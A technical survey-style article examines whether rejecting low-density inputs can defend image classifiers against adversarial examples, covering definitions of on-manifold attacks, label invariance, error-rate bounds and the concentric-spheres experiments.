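# On-manifold adversarial examples and the limits of rejecting inputs by density

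## The proposal to refuse unlikely inputs, and its four premises

Density-based rejection is a proposed defence for machine-learning classifiers. A second model runs alongside the classifier and estimates how likely each input is under the distribution that produced the training data. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system declines to answer. The idea is that an input altered to fool the classifier will look unlike ordinary data, so rejecting unlikely inputs should catch it, whatever alteration the attacker chose. The main alternative, adversarial training, trains the classifier on altered inputs. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) note in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that classifiers trained this way usually generalise poorly to kinds of attack absent from their training.

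### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For a colour image, the input is a row of numbers giving the red, green and blue values of each pixel. An image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so it is a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Ordinary inputs, both during training and afterwards, come from one probability distribution over that space, called the data distribution.

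An adversarial example is an input, usually a slightly changed natural one, that the classifier gets wrong although its true label has not changed. The attacker starts from an ordinary input x and may move to any x′ within a distance ε, the perturbation budget. A common choice of distance is the largest change to any single number: with pixel values running from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.02 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 2% of the full range. A horse is still a horse after that. Researchers score a classifier f by its robust error, which Chen and colleagues write as

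$$R_\epsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,x')\le\epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\right].$$

This is the share of ordinary inputs x, with true label y, for which at least one point within the budget gets a wrong answer. Because of the maximum, one such point is enough to count as a failure, however rare these points are in the neighbourhood.

### Permission not to answer

A reject option lets the classifier abstain. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces it back to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. A system with a reject option has a predictor that produces labels and a rejector that decides whether to release them. The system can fail by refusing an input that the predictor would have got right, or by accepting one that the predictor gets wrong. A system that refuses everything never accepts an input that the predictor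 gets wrong, so a detection figure means little without the false rejection rate α, the share of ordinary inputs that the rejector refuses.

Refusing an altered input still has a downside. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that refuses a slightly marked speed-limit sign and then needs a human to step in. The usual scoring leaves out this downside because it counts refusing any altered input as a success. Chen and colleagues tested CCAT, a defence from 2020 that refuses inputs on which the classifier's confidence is low. By the usual scoring, it reached 75.50% robust accuracy against alterations of up to 0.4 while refusing only 1.82% of clean handwritten digits. Yet for 99.30% of the test digits, CCAT would refuse some alteration no larger than 0.02, which an attacker could use to stop the system from working.

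A predictor can refuse an input on two grounds, and the proposal needs only the second. Hendrickx and colleagues call the first ambiguity rejection, where the predictor cannot recover the right relation between input and label, for instance because the classes overlap. They call the second novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike anything in the training set. The standard rule for ambiguity, set out in Bishop's *Neural Networks* (1995), is to compute the probability of each class given the input, P(C|x), and refuse if the largest falls below a threshold. A doubtful medical image, for example, then goes to a human expert.

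That rule is of little use against strange inputs, and Bayes' theorem shows why. The class probability is

$$P(C_k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid C_k)\,P(C_k)}{p(x)},$$

and the division by p(x) removes all trace of how likely the input was in the first place. Take two equally common classes on a line, each a bell curve of width 1, centred at 0 and at 1. At x = 10, far from both, the second class has a probability of about 0.9999, so an ambiguity rule accepts the input with hardly any doubt. The density p(x) there is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. Density-based rejection keeps the p(x) that the ambiguity rule divides away.

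The rejector considers only the density of the input. It is a filter in front of the predictor, and Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any predictor and that engineers can add it to a classifier already in use. They also note that a filter that shares no information with the predictor cannot use information about where the predictor makes mistakes. Two classifiers with entirely different mistakes would get exactly the same refusals, so the defence can only work if the mistakes happen to lie where the density is low.

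### Density and the models that estimate it

A probability density measures how concentrated probability is around a point. The probability of a region comes from adding up the density over it, so it depends on the region's volume as well as the density there. For example, the standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has a density of 0.399 at 0. The probability of landing exactly on 0 is zero, while the probability of landing between −0.05 and 0.05 is about 0.399 × 0.1, or 4%. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1. The same curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 peaks at 3.99.

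Most of a high-dimensional space contains no data. For example, nearly every setting of 3,072 pixel values looks like static. The manifold hypothesis is the more precise claim that the data lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Photographs of one rigid object on a turntable, under fixed light, are an extreme case. Only the angle varies, so the pictures form a closed one-dimensional curve in the 3,072-dimensional space. A small push in a random direction almost certainly moves a picture off the curve and yields one that no turntable would have produced.

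Nobody knows the true density of natural images, so the defence needs an estimate. Generative models, which are trained to imitate the data distribution, supply one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues studied several kinds in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). Autoregressive models treat an image as a sequence of values, give each value a probability that depends on the earlier ones, and multiply these probabilities together. Flow-based models use an invertible function to map the image to a point in a simple distribution, then correct that point's density for how much the function stretches space. Both give an exact density under the model, while variational autoencoders, which describe an image through a set of hidden variables, give only an approximate one. Nalisnick and colleagues left out generative adversarial networks because evaluating their likelihood,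 the field's loose term for the density a trained model assigns to an input, was an open problem.

Since the densities of images are absurdly large or small numbers, papers usually report them in bits per dimension: take the logarithm to base 2, change the sign, and divide by the number of dimensions,

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}.$$

Fewer bits mean higher likelihood. With 256 brightness levels, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all of them scores 8. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a flow-based model, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. It averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 photographs held out from training. Dividing by D makes differences look smaller than they are. A gap of 0.1 bits per dimension, across 3,072 dimensions, is a factor of about 10⁹² in density.

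### The threshold rule

The rule is to refuse an input x if p(x) < t. The designer picks a tolerable false rejection rate α and sets t so that p(x) < t for a share α of ordinary data.

A standard Gaussian variable lands more than 1.96 from its mean 5% of the time, so for α = 5% the threshold t is the density at 1.96, which is 0.058. The rule accepts an input at 1.5, where the density is 0.130, and refuses one at 2.5, where the density is 0.018. Even with no attacker, it refuses one ordinary input in twenty.

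The false rejection rate alone does not determine this region. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that infinitely many regions contain 95% of a distribution. One could accept everything below 1.645, or everything except values within 0.063 of the mean, which would reject the most typical values. The density rule chooses the smallest such region, here an interval 3.92 long. That choice is the best possible if strange inputs are spread evenly over the whole input space, an assumption that designers adopt when they use the rule, usually without stating it.

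Images have no table of Gaussian tails to consult, so the designer scores a set of ordinary data, sorts the scores, and picks a threshold from the list. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, does this for 1,000 spectra, using a mixture of several Gaussians as the density. It flags the 1% with the lowest log-likelihood, which puts the threshold at −25.32. As the book notes, the method always flags the same share, so ten of the 1,000 spectra become candidate outliers whether or not anything is wrong with them.

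Many experiments avoid picking a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen strange input as stranger than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank ordinary inputs as stranger.

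### From oil pipelines to adversaries

The usual reference for the rule is Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), first presented at a conference in 1993. Companies hesitated to rely on neural networks because nobody could show that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use, and Bishop considered novel inputs an important source of errors. He relates the novelty of an input to the reliability of the network's output, and tests a quantitative measure of novelty on monitoring oil flow in pipelines that carry several fluids at once.

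*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) describes Bishop's proposal as the first to use generative models to detect inputs from a foreign distribution, with a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood. The idea of refusing unfamiliar inputs is older. Hendrickx and colleagues cite work on it from 1985, and a 1993 paper under the name "distance rejection". Roberts and Tarassenko also used densities in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (1994). They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to "normal" states of a system, put a novelty threshold on it, and used the result to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

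These early density estimates suited inputs with few dimensions. Bishop's estimate used radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps placed around the data, and *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) remarks that such methods typically do not scale to the high-dimensional data of deep learning. Deep generative models appeared to overcome this limitation, and the proposal returned. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a panel discussion at a 2017 workshop as a recent instance. They explain that where the density is low, the classifier probably did not see enough examples to make a reliable decision.

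By then the rule also had to catch inputs that an attacker had chosen to do the most damage, which is harder than catching an oil pipeline's drift into a state that the training data did not cover. Hendrickx and colleagues list adversarial examples alongside broken sensors and gradual drift as reasons why an input may differ from the training data, although only adversarial examples are chosen deliberately.

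### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument for density-based rejection as a defence against adversarial examples needs four premises:

1. Adversarial inputs lie where the data distribution has little or no density.
2. Low density is a fit measure of strangeness.
3. A learned model reports low density at those inputs.
4. This stays true when the attacker knows the rejector.

Premise 1 concerns the true data distribution and the classifier, not a generative model. The manifold picture makes it plausible, since most small perturbations leave the surface on which the data lie. But an attacker does not choose perturbations at random, and a classifier may also make errors on the surface itself. In the Gaussian example, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 who starts from 1.8 can reach anything between 1.3 and 2.3. If the classifier errs only beyond 1.96, the rule catches every attack. If it also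 errs at 1.4, where the density is 0.150, the attacker can move there and the rule will accept the input, even though the rule uses the exact density. Raising t above 0.150 would stop this attack, but the rule would then refuse 16% of ordinary inputs. So if premise 1 failed, better density estimation would not catch the errors, and the only remedies would be a better classifier or a larger α.

Even if adversarial inputs are strange, the rule works only if strange inputs have lower density than ordinary ones. This is premise 2. In thousands of dimensions, a region of modest density can have so much volume that it holds nearly all the data, while almost none fall near the point of highest density. The premise is therefore less obvious than it seems in one dimension with a single peak. Le Lan and Dinh question it directly by asking how a density rule would behave given the true density and unlimited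 data. If the rule failed even then, fixing it would require a different score or an extra assumption about what counts as strange.

Premise 3 concerns learning. Training adjusts a generative model to raise the average log-density of the training examples. Because the total probability must remain 1, density that rises in some places must fall in others, but the training objective does not specify where it falls. The training examples do not include the inputs that the model will have to refuse, so its density at an adversarial example is an extrapolation. Nalisnick and colleagues report models that gave unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than their own training data. A failure of premise 3 alone, with premises 1 and 2 intact, would be the most hopeful kind for the defence, since rejecting inputs by their true density would still work and the remaining task would be to build models that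 approximate that density more closely.

Premise 4 extends the claim from typical attacks to all attacks. An attacker who doesn't know about the rejector looks for any x′ within the budget that the classifier gets wrong. An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, also requires that p(x′) ≥ t. Even if 99 in 100 of the classifier's errors near x have low density, the attacker needs to find only one that doesn't. Chen and colleagues observe that strong adaptive attacks have broken most proposed defences, which is a reason to discount any detection rate measured on attacks that ignore the rejector. If premises 1 to 3 held for attacks that ignore the rejector but premise 4 failed, the filter would still be useful against broken sensors and careless attackers, much as in Bishop's pipelines, but it would give no security against an opponent who had studied it.

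## What counts as an adversarial example on the data distribution

Premise 1 is that adversarial inputs lie where the data distribution has little or no density. Testing it requires deciding whether a given adversarial input is on or off the distribution. Researchers use at least three criteria for this, usually all called "on-manifold", and these can give different answers for the same image.

### Three meanings of "on-manifold"

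The simplest criterion is that the input lies in the support of the data distribution, the region where the distribution can produce inputs. A point is in the support if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses this criterion. Its data lie on two concentric spheres, one for each class, and its attack can move a point anywhere on its own sphere but not off it. The point therefore stays in the support, and its true class doesn't change because the sphere determines the class.

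A stricter criterion counts x as on-manifold if its density p(x) is at least a threshold t. Density-based rejectors apply this criterion, which can exclude points in a distribution's thin tails even though they belong to its support. For example, the support of the standard Gaussian is the whole real line, so it contains every input, but the density at 6 is about 6 × 10⁻⁹, which is below any sensible threshold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, mean the support when they describe a search for hard images "irrespective of their likelihood under the data distribution".

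If the data lie exactly on a surface, they have no ordinary density over the full pixel space, because a surface has no volume. One can instead measure density along the surface, or add a little noise to the data, which gives a density that is high near the surface and falls off away from it.

Nobody can write down the support of real photographs, so most experiments use a third criterion, the range of a trained generator. A generator turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image, and its range is the set of images that it can output. The attacker searches over codes instead of pixels. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a generator of handwritten digits with codes of 64 numbers, plus an "inverter" that estimates the code of a given image. They then looked for the nearest code whose image changed the classifier's answer. Stutz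 and colleagues follow the classifier's gradient. Starting from the code z of an image with label y, they look for a small shift ζ that makes the classifier's loss L as large as possible:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta,$$

where dec is the generator and η limits the change to each number in the code. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) still works on this principle, with the decoder of a pretrained diffusion model in the generator's place.

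The generator's range and the data distribution's support can differ in both directions. Some generated images look like nothing in the data. Stutz and colleagues concede that their adversarial examples are not always part of the true manifold, and point to a misshapen letter "A". A real image may also have no code that reproduces it exactly. Zhao and colleagues train their inverter to make the reconstruction error small, but this doesn't guarantee an error of zero.

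The range also does not correspond to a density threshold. Stutz and colleagues keep each of the ten numbers in a code between −2 and 2, where ordinary codes follow a standard Gaussian. This range includes the code with all ten numbers at 2, although the density there is only e⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁹, of its value at the centre. It excludes a code with one number at 2.1 and the rest at 0, where the density is still 11% of the central value.

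A few papers define the manifold even more broadly. *OMG-ATTACK* (2023) includes every image that a perfect recogniser would assign to one of the classes. By that definition, a child's drawing of a horse is on the manifold of a photographic dataset. By contrast, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explicitly treats the support as smaller than the set of images people can label, since datasets are often cleaned and standardised selections.

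Of these criteria, only the support depends on the data distribution alone, without a threshold or trained model, so the unqualified term "on-manifold" is best reserved for inputs in the support. An on-manifold adversarial example is then an input in the support that the classifier gets wrong, even though its true label hasn't changed. An off-manifold adversarial example lies outside the support, though people would still give it the original label.

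### The label has to stay the same

Stutz and colleagues put the condition on the label into their Definition 1. Given an image x with label y, a perturbed version x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example if

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid\tilde{x}) > p(y'\mid\tilde{x}) \;\text{ for every } y' \neq y.$$

For an input x̃ to count as an adversarial example on the data distribution, the classifier must mislabel it, and the original label must still have the highest posterior p(y|x̃), which is the probability of label y given x̃ under the true distribution. The second requirement is called label invariance.

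Researchers usually assume that perturbing pixels leaves the true label unchanged, because the budget is small. This assumption is much less safe on the manifold, because the attacker moves in the directions in which real data vary, and some of those directions lead from a 5 to a 6. A classifier that answers "6" once the image has become a 6 is right. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gives a clear example, in which an on-manifold attack meant to turn a 7 into a 9 adds a circle at the top of the 7. Zhao and colleagues require only that the classifier's answer change. To get from "church" to "tower", their method narrowed buildings and in one case turned a tree into a tower, and it is doubtful whether the classifier made a mistake there.

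The condition can determine whether any accurate classifier counts as robust. Suppose class 1 always produces the input 0 and class −1 always produces the input ε. A classifier can separate the two perfectly, but if every input within ε of 0 had to keep label 1, no accurate classifier could be robust, however small ε is. *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* points out that the posterior probability of class 1 at ε is zero, so moving from 0 to ε does not produce an adversarial example.

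Stutz and colleagues make the same complaint about a well-known 2018 argument by Tsipras and colleagues that robustness and accuracy can conflict. In a simplified version, one feature matches the label 90% of the time, and a second follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at 3 for class 1 and −3 for the other class. The attacker may shift the second feature by 6. Take an input of class 1 whose first feature matches the other class and whose second feature is 3. After the attacker shifts the second feature to −3, the other class is 9 × e¹⁸, or about 600 million, times more likely. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their objection depends on their definition of an adversarial example, and someone who cares about the attacker's power to change the evidence could reasonably choose another.

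Experimenters try to preserve the label by training a separate generator for each class, or one generator that takes the class as an input. Stutz and colleagues also tried a single generator for all classes, but some digits crossed into another class even after they cut the permitted change to each latent number from 0.3 to 0.1.

Even a generator given a class to draw sometimes produces images that don't belong to it. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) had five crowd workers label each generated digit and took the majority vote. In attacks on two classifiers, 86.6% and 88.8% of the images belonged to the intended class, so more than one in ten "successes" were not adversarial examples. For the digit 1, only 48.3% and 57.3% belonged to the intended class. The workers' majority votes were right on 99.6% of ordinary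 digits, so careless labelling does not explain the gap. Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024), who surveyed attacks of this kind on images in *How Real Is Real?*, say such checks are still too rare.

A small pixel budget also doesn't guarantee that an attacked image still fits its original label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a highly robust CIFAR-10 image classifier with the standard budget of 8/255 per colour value. From a small human study, they estimate that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a change within the same budget led both a model and people to mistake a house for a road, although the people were a lecture audience choosing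 from a short list of classes.

The posterior in Definition 1 is undefined where the data distribution has zero density, so the supplement restricts the definition to inputs with p(x̃) > 0 and leaves a more general one to future work. For off-manifold inputs, the true label has to come from human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues formalise this as an oracle that returns either a class or, for images that nobody could label, "garbage".

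### Unrestricted, natural and invariance-based examples

Song and colleagues call an image an unrestricted adversarial example if it looks realistic to people and the classifier labels it differently than they do. It need not resemble any starting image. They describe an attacker who manufactures a new stop sign with a different font or size instead of putting stickers on an old one. Drivers would still recognise the sign, so its correct label is still "stop sign". But it could lie outside the support of the data distribution, because ordinary traffic may never contain such a sign.

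"Natural" is a looser term, used for both generated images and real photographs. Zhao and colleagues apply it to images from a generator. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) calls the images it produces with a diffusion model "natural, unrestricted adversarial examples", combining the two terms. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues use it for real, unaltered photographs. They collected images from websites, removed those that a fixed classifier labelled correctly, and picked clear ones from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the classifier filter and 80 made the final selection.

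The photographs in the new collection are real, but they do not follow the training distribution. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much two collections of images differ, is about 1 between two ordinary portions of the ImageNet dataset and about 50 between ImageNet and the new collection. Because the distance compares whole collections, it cannot show that any single photograph lies outside the support of the training distribution. Keeping only misclassified images would also shift the statistics, even if every image had come from ImageNet.

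In an invariance-based adversarial example, the attacker changes the input's true class while the classifier's answer stays the same, which is the reverse of the usual attack. Tramèr and colleagues turn a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and the classifiers they describe as excessively invariant still classify it as a 3. They also attacked a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. The guarantee held, but it covered images whose true label had changed. On altered digits within that limit, the classifier's answers matched people's labels in 60% of cases when an algorithm had made the changes and in 12% when a person had.

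Definition 1 excludes these cases because the classifier still gives the label of the starting image. They are errors nonetheless, and whether an error counts as conventional or invariance-based can depend on where the attacker starts. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a classifier for the two spheres that ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. The classifier mistakes a point on the outer sphere for an inner one if enough of the point's length lies in the ignored coordinates. That point is a conventional adversarial example if the attacker started elsewhere on the outer sphere, and an invariance-based one if the attacker started on the inner sphere. A rejector receives only the final input, so its decision cannot depend on the starting point.

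### Hard cases

If a digit is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, Definition 1 excludes it, since neither label is strictly more probable. At 51% to 49%, the digit is an adversarial example for any classifier that chooses the less probable label, although even the best possible classifier would be wrong about such digits 49% of the time. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) describes a generator built to produce ambiguous digits, and notes that some people may find certain ones invalid rather than ambiguous. Attacks can also produce ambiguous inputs. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, NatADiff, that steers a diffusion model towards the intersection of the true class and the adversarial one. Density is little help in rejecting ambiguous digits, because they may be common or rare. The ambiguity rule, which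 refuses inputs with no clearly most probable class, suits them better.

A valid but very rare image can meet a criterion based on support and fail one based on density. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) collected pictures that had fooled a phone app for recognising hot dogs, including one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. People do take such photographs, so the picture is plausibly in the support of the app's input distribution, and its correct label is clear. Its density is presumably very low. Rejecting low-density inputs would avoid this error, but it would also reject equally unusual pictures that the app classifies correctly.

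The misshapen "A" is the reverse case, because it lies in the generator's range but the process that made the real letters would never produce it. Its posterior is undefined and misclassifying it adds nothing to the test error, so it is not evidence against premise 1. It could still be a problem for premise 3, since a density model with the same flaws as the generator might well accept it.

### Counting the errors that remain

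An error inside the support is an ordinary test error found by deliberate search. Stutz and colleagues, who found such errors by searching over generators' outputs, call them "merely generalization errors". A single point usually has zero probability, but the error normally extends to nearby inputs. If a neural network scores one class strictly higher than the others at a point, it predicts the same class for all inputs close enough to it. By the definition of the support, that neighbourhood has positive probability. Unless the true label also changes within it, random test inputs will sometimes land there and be misclassified, although perhaps too rarely for a test set of practical size to reveal the error.

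An attacker may not need a clever search to find an error. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Against a classifier with a 1% error rate, this takes 100 attempts on average.

How much can a rejector help? Write E for the error set, the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and μ(E) for its probability under the data distribution, which is the error rate. Let the rejector refuse a set R of probability α. The errors it accepts then have probability

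$$\mu(E \setminus R) = \mu(E) - \mu(E \cap R) \;\ge\; \mu(E) - \alpha,$$

because the refused errors cannot outweigh the whole refused set. This is elementary reasoning about sets, not a published theorem, and it holds for any rejector, including one that knows the exact density. With a 10% error rate and α = 5%, accepted errors must make up at least 5% of all inputs. With a 1% error rate and the same α, the bound is negative and rules nothing out: the refused 5% has ample room for every error. What matters then is where the errors lie.

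Suppose the classifier's errors are unrelated to density. Of 10,000 ordinary inputs, the classifier gets 100 wrong, and the rejector refuses the 500 with the lowest density. Those 500 include 5 of the errors, their proportionate share. The other 95 errors are among the 9,500 accepted inputs, so accuracy on accepted inputs is still 99%. The rejector has refused 495 inputs that the classifier would have got right, and the test set attack now takes about 105 attempts instead of 100.

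The outcome changes if errors cluster where the density is low. For the same 10,000 inputs:

| Where the 100 errors lie | Errors refused | Errors accepted | Accuracy on accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All among the 95% with highest density | 0 | 100 | 98.95% |
| Unrelated to density | 5 | 95 | 99.00% |
| Half among the 5% with lowest density | 50 | 50 | 99.47% |
| All among the 5% with lowest density | 100 | 0 | 100% |

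If the rejector refuses a share r of the errors, the error rate on accepted inputs is μ(E)(1 − r)/(1 − α). Rejection improves accuracy only when r exceeds α, meaning that errors are more common among refused inputs than among all inputs. This is plausible for natural images, since classifiers train on fewer examples of rare ones, but it has to be measured for each classifier and dataset.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, co-author Ian Goodfellow objects to judging security by how often ordinary inputs cause errors, because an error that is easy to find and repeat can be dangerous even if its probability is zero. He is right, and off-manifold adversarial examples are errors of this kind. They are also the errors a density rule is most likely to catch, but the count above omits them because they contribute nothing to μ(E).

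For errors inside the support, the error count if anything overstates how much protection the rejector gives. Suppose the rejector refuses 99 of the 100 errors. Accuracy on accepted inputs rises to about 99.99%, and the test set attack now needs 10,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can alter inputs doesn't need that many, because nearly every ordinary input can be within the perturbation budget of an error even when the total probability of errors is very small.

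## Two concentric spheres: errors that no density threshold can see

Gilmer and colleagues chose two concentric spheres as their data, so they knew the distribution exactly and did not need a generator. This let them directly test the assumption behind several defences of the time that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold.

### Searching without leaving the sphere

Each input is a point in n-dimensional space, at distance 1 from the origin for one class and 1.3 for the other. Both classes are equally likely, as are all directions from the origin. To sample a point, one draws a vector of n independent standard Gaussian numbers, scales it to length 1, and multiplies it by 1.3 if the point belongs on the outer sphere. The value 1.3 was arbitrary. Most of the experiments use n = 500.

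The task is easy to solve by hand. Compute the length of the input and compare it with 1.15, halfway between the two radii.

In 500 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so two random points on the inner sphere are usually about √2, or 1.41, apart. When Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 random points there, the closest pair was still 1.25 apart. A move of 0.2 is therefore small compared with the distances between points.

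Their attack starts from a point x with label y and looks for a point x̂ that makes the classifier's loss L as large as possible without changing the length:

$$\max_{\hat{x}}\; L(\hat{x}, y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\hat{x}\|_2 = \|x\|_2 .$$

Each step moves the point by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then rescales it to its original length. The search stops at the first error when looking for a nearby one, but runs for the full 1,000 steps when looking for the worst. Finding the nearest error is intractable in general, so the search may miss it, and the true distances can be shorter than the measured ones.

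### No errors in 20 million tests

The first classifier was an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. It was trained for a million steps with 50 new points at each step, or 50 million points in total. Gilmer and colleagues then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and found no errors, which gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.5 in 10 million.

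The attack still found errors on the inner sphere. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error it found was 0.18, about an eighth of the typical distance between two random points. In the networks for which Gilmer and colleagues plotted these distances, nearly every point's distance was close to the average.

Two-dimensional slices show how this is possible. In a random slice, the network's decision boundary is close to the ideal circle halfway between the spheres. In a slice that contains the direction of a worst-case error, the boundary bulges so far that the network confidently assigns points of length greater than 2 to the inner sphere. In a slice that contains two such directions, the network misclassifies the entire outer circle. These error regions look large in the slices, but random sampling almost never lands in them.

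The results depend heavily on the number of dimensions, n. With n = 2 and only 100 training points, the same network made no errors on the spheres. For the values of n tested between 10 and 90, the attack eventually stopped finding errors, which does not prove that none were left. At n = 100 the average distance settled at about 0.7, and at n = 500 at about 0.18.

### A network whose errors can be read off its coefficients

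One might blame the ReLU network, since piecewise-linear units are an awkward way to compute a length. Gilmer and colleagues therefore built a network that suits the task better. Its 1,000 hidden units square their inputs, and its output is the sum of the squares, multiplied by one learned number and shifted by another. After a rotation of the coordinates, which makes no difference to a sphere, the output is

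$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i z_i^2 - 1,$$

where the z's are the rotated coordinates and the α's depend on the learned weights. A positive output means "outer sphere".

The decision boundary, where the sum equals 1, is an ellipsoid centred at the origin that crosses axis i at distance 1/√αᵢ. The classifier is perfect exactly when this ellipsoid fits between the two spheres, so every crossing distance must be between 1 and R = 1.3. This means every αᵢ must lie in [1/R², 1], or about [0.592, 1]. If one coefficient is 1.1, the ellipsoid crosses that axis at 0.953, inside the inner sphere, and the network misclassifies inner points near that axis as outer ones. Similarly, a coefficient below 0.592 causes errors on the outer sphere.

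With an unlimited supply of training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the permitted range, and there were no adversarial examples. With one million training points, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside this range. Gilmer and colleagues give inconsistent figures for this run. In their main account, 325 of the 500 coefficients are outside the range and the estimated error rate is 10⁻²⁰. In the caption to the histogram of the same coefficients, the figures are 394 and 10⁻¹¹, and a later passage repeats the 10⁻¹¹. Both error rates are too low for any feasible test set to reveal that the coefficients are wrong.

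They get these error rates from the coefficients. A random point on the inner sphere is a vector u of Gaussian numbers divided by its length, and the network gets it wrong when Σ(αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is positive. This is a sum of many independent terms, so it roughly follows a bell curve with mean m and variance s²:

$$m = \sum_{i}(\alpha_i - 1), \qquad s^2 = 2\sum_{i}(\alpha_i-1)^2, \qquad \text{error rate} \approx 1-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right),$$

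where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. The formula in the main text of their paper lacks the minus sign and gives the variance where the standard deviation belongs. Since m is negative for an accurate network, the formula as printed would assign such a network an error rate near 100%. Their appendix has the correct version.

An invented example shows how wrong coefficients can still give right answers. Of the 500 coefficients, 250 are 0.5 and 250 are 1.1, so all are outside the permitted range. For a random point on the inner sphere, the weighted sum of squares is about 0.80, give or take 0.02, which is well below 1. On the outer sphere it is about 1.35, well above 1. The bell-curve formula gives an error rate of around 10⁻¹⁸ on the inner sphere, but a standard tail bound (Chernoff's) shows that the rate is below 10⁻³¹. Estimates this far into the tail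 are crude, so the exponents that Gilmer and colleagues report should not be taken literally either. Yet a typical inner point has to move only 0.36 along the sphere to reach an error. The attacker enlarges the coordinates with coefficient 1.1 and shrinks the others until the sum passes 1.

Further training can create such errors. Gilmer and colleagues started one network with every coefficient in the permitted range and kept training it. The average loss on test data kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the attack was finding errors again. Training minimises the average loss, so it can favour a change that makes the network slightly more certain about typical points, even if the change greatly increases the loss in a direction that random points almost never take.

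By their estimate, even a network that ignores 62% of its 2,000 input coordinates can have an error rate of only 10⁻¹⁴. Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that measures length from 490 of the 500 coordinates. An attacker can start from any point on the outer sphere, shrink those 490 coordinates until their length falls below the classifier's threshold, then enlarge the other 10 until the total length is 1.3 again. With a threshold of 1.13, for example, a typical point has to move about 0.49. The chance that a random outer point already lies in the error region is roughly 10⁻²⁴, but the attacker can move any outer point into that region without leaving the sphere.

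### How close the nearest error must be

All these classifiers have rare errors that lie close to typical points. Gilmer and colleagues proved that on the sphere this is unavoidable, whatever the classifier, once the error rate is not extremely small. Let E be the part of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong and μ the share of the inner sphere it covers. The average distance to the nearest error is

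$$d(E) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{e\in E}\|x-e\|_2\Big],$$

with x drawn at random from the inner sphere. For a given μ, how large can d(E) be?

For a given error rate, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is largest when all the errors form one cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality for spheres, which Gilmer and colleagues take from a 1977 paper by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman. Among all sets that cover the same share of the sphere, a cap has the fewest points within any given distance of it, so the average distance to it is the largest. Splitting the errors into many small patches would put them closer to a typical point.

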